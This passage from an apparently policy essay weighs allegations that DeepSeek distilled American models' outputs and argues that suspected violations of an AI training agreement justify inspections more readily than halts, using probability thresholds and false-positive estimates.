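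The logs could show that DeepSeek staff asked Claude questions, but not what they did with the answers. They might have used some answers to compare the two models. But the requests Anthropic describes, such as asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, fit distillation better than casual use. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned by copying other models' reasoning, but accepted that the web text it was trained on probably included some AI output. That would be an innocent reason for R1 to sound like an American model, but it can't explain disguised accounts.

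OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies with separate logs, so their claims may be independent. But both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for export controls it already supported. In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying through tens of thousands of accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). Anthropic had used the same phrase in February and counted about 24,000 accounts. The government may have had its own evidence, but an observer who can't tell whether it did should not count its memo as a third source.

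DeepSeek quite likely used American models' answers in some of its training. How much this contributed to its models is unknown, and no neutral body has examined the evidence.

### Inspection or halt

The fifth premise is about what happens after a finding. The mission's report could only lead to investigations and trials, in which someone else would test its conclusions. A finding on reasonable grounds about AI could oblige the accused either to admit inspectors or to stop training. Neither option copies an existing proposal.

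How sure one should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting against a real violation brings a benefit *B*, and acting against an innocent developer does harm *C*, then action is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). The table sets *B* at 10 in each case. The values of *C* are guesses, chosen to show how the threshold moves.

| Response | Harm if the developer is innocent | Lowest probability that justifies it |
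|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 9% |
| Pause of 30 days | 5 | 33% |
| Halt until the developer proves its innocence | 40 | 80% |

On these figures, two reports that repeat one source (21 per cent in the earlier example) are enough for an inspection. Two independent reports (57 per cent) would also justify a short pause, but not a halt.

A serious argument for halting training early is that an investigation could take too long. The mission published its first report 17 months after the Human Rights Council created it, and the IAEA took almost four years to reach its conclusion about Dair Alzour. The fingerprint in V4 came to light seven months after the model's release. A forbidden training run could be over in three months, and its owner could copy the finished model to another country within hours. If the model were dangerous enough, a correct finding after that would be of little use.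 People who expect a catastrophe from such a model would set *B* far above 10, which would lower every threshold in the table.

But a very large *B* can justify almost any accusation, and supporters of the Iraq war argued in much this way. False accusations would also be common. Suppose an agency watches 200 data centres and two are breaking the rules. Its method catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, it would flag 1.8 guilty sites and 9.9 innocent ones. If every flag led to a halt, five or six honest developers would have to stop for each violator. Some would leave the agreement, and governments would learn that they could hold back a rival by accusing it.

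A finding on reasonable grounds is therefore better used to justify an inspection. This use is also closer to the Court's judgment, which set a much lower standard for the duty to investigate than for a finding of genocide. In the example, five of every six inspections find nothing, which is tolerable as long as inspections are quick and protect trade secrets.

An inspection that takes months to arrange would still come too late to catch a 90-day run. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to preserve its logs and leave its chips in place from the moment the agency requests a visit. This would be a small burden for an honest company. If inspectors found records that didn't match the declared work, or the developer moved its chips, the case for a short pause would be much stronger than when it rested on the original suspicion alone.

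A developer might refuse to admit inspectors. If it had agreed to admit them, the refusal would itself be a violation, and other states could respond by cutting off its supply of chips. They could do this without claiming to know that a secret training run existed. Governments made that kind of claim about Iraq's weapons and were wrong. A state that never joined the agreement would break no promise by refusing, and investigators would again have to judge it from outside.
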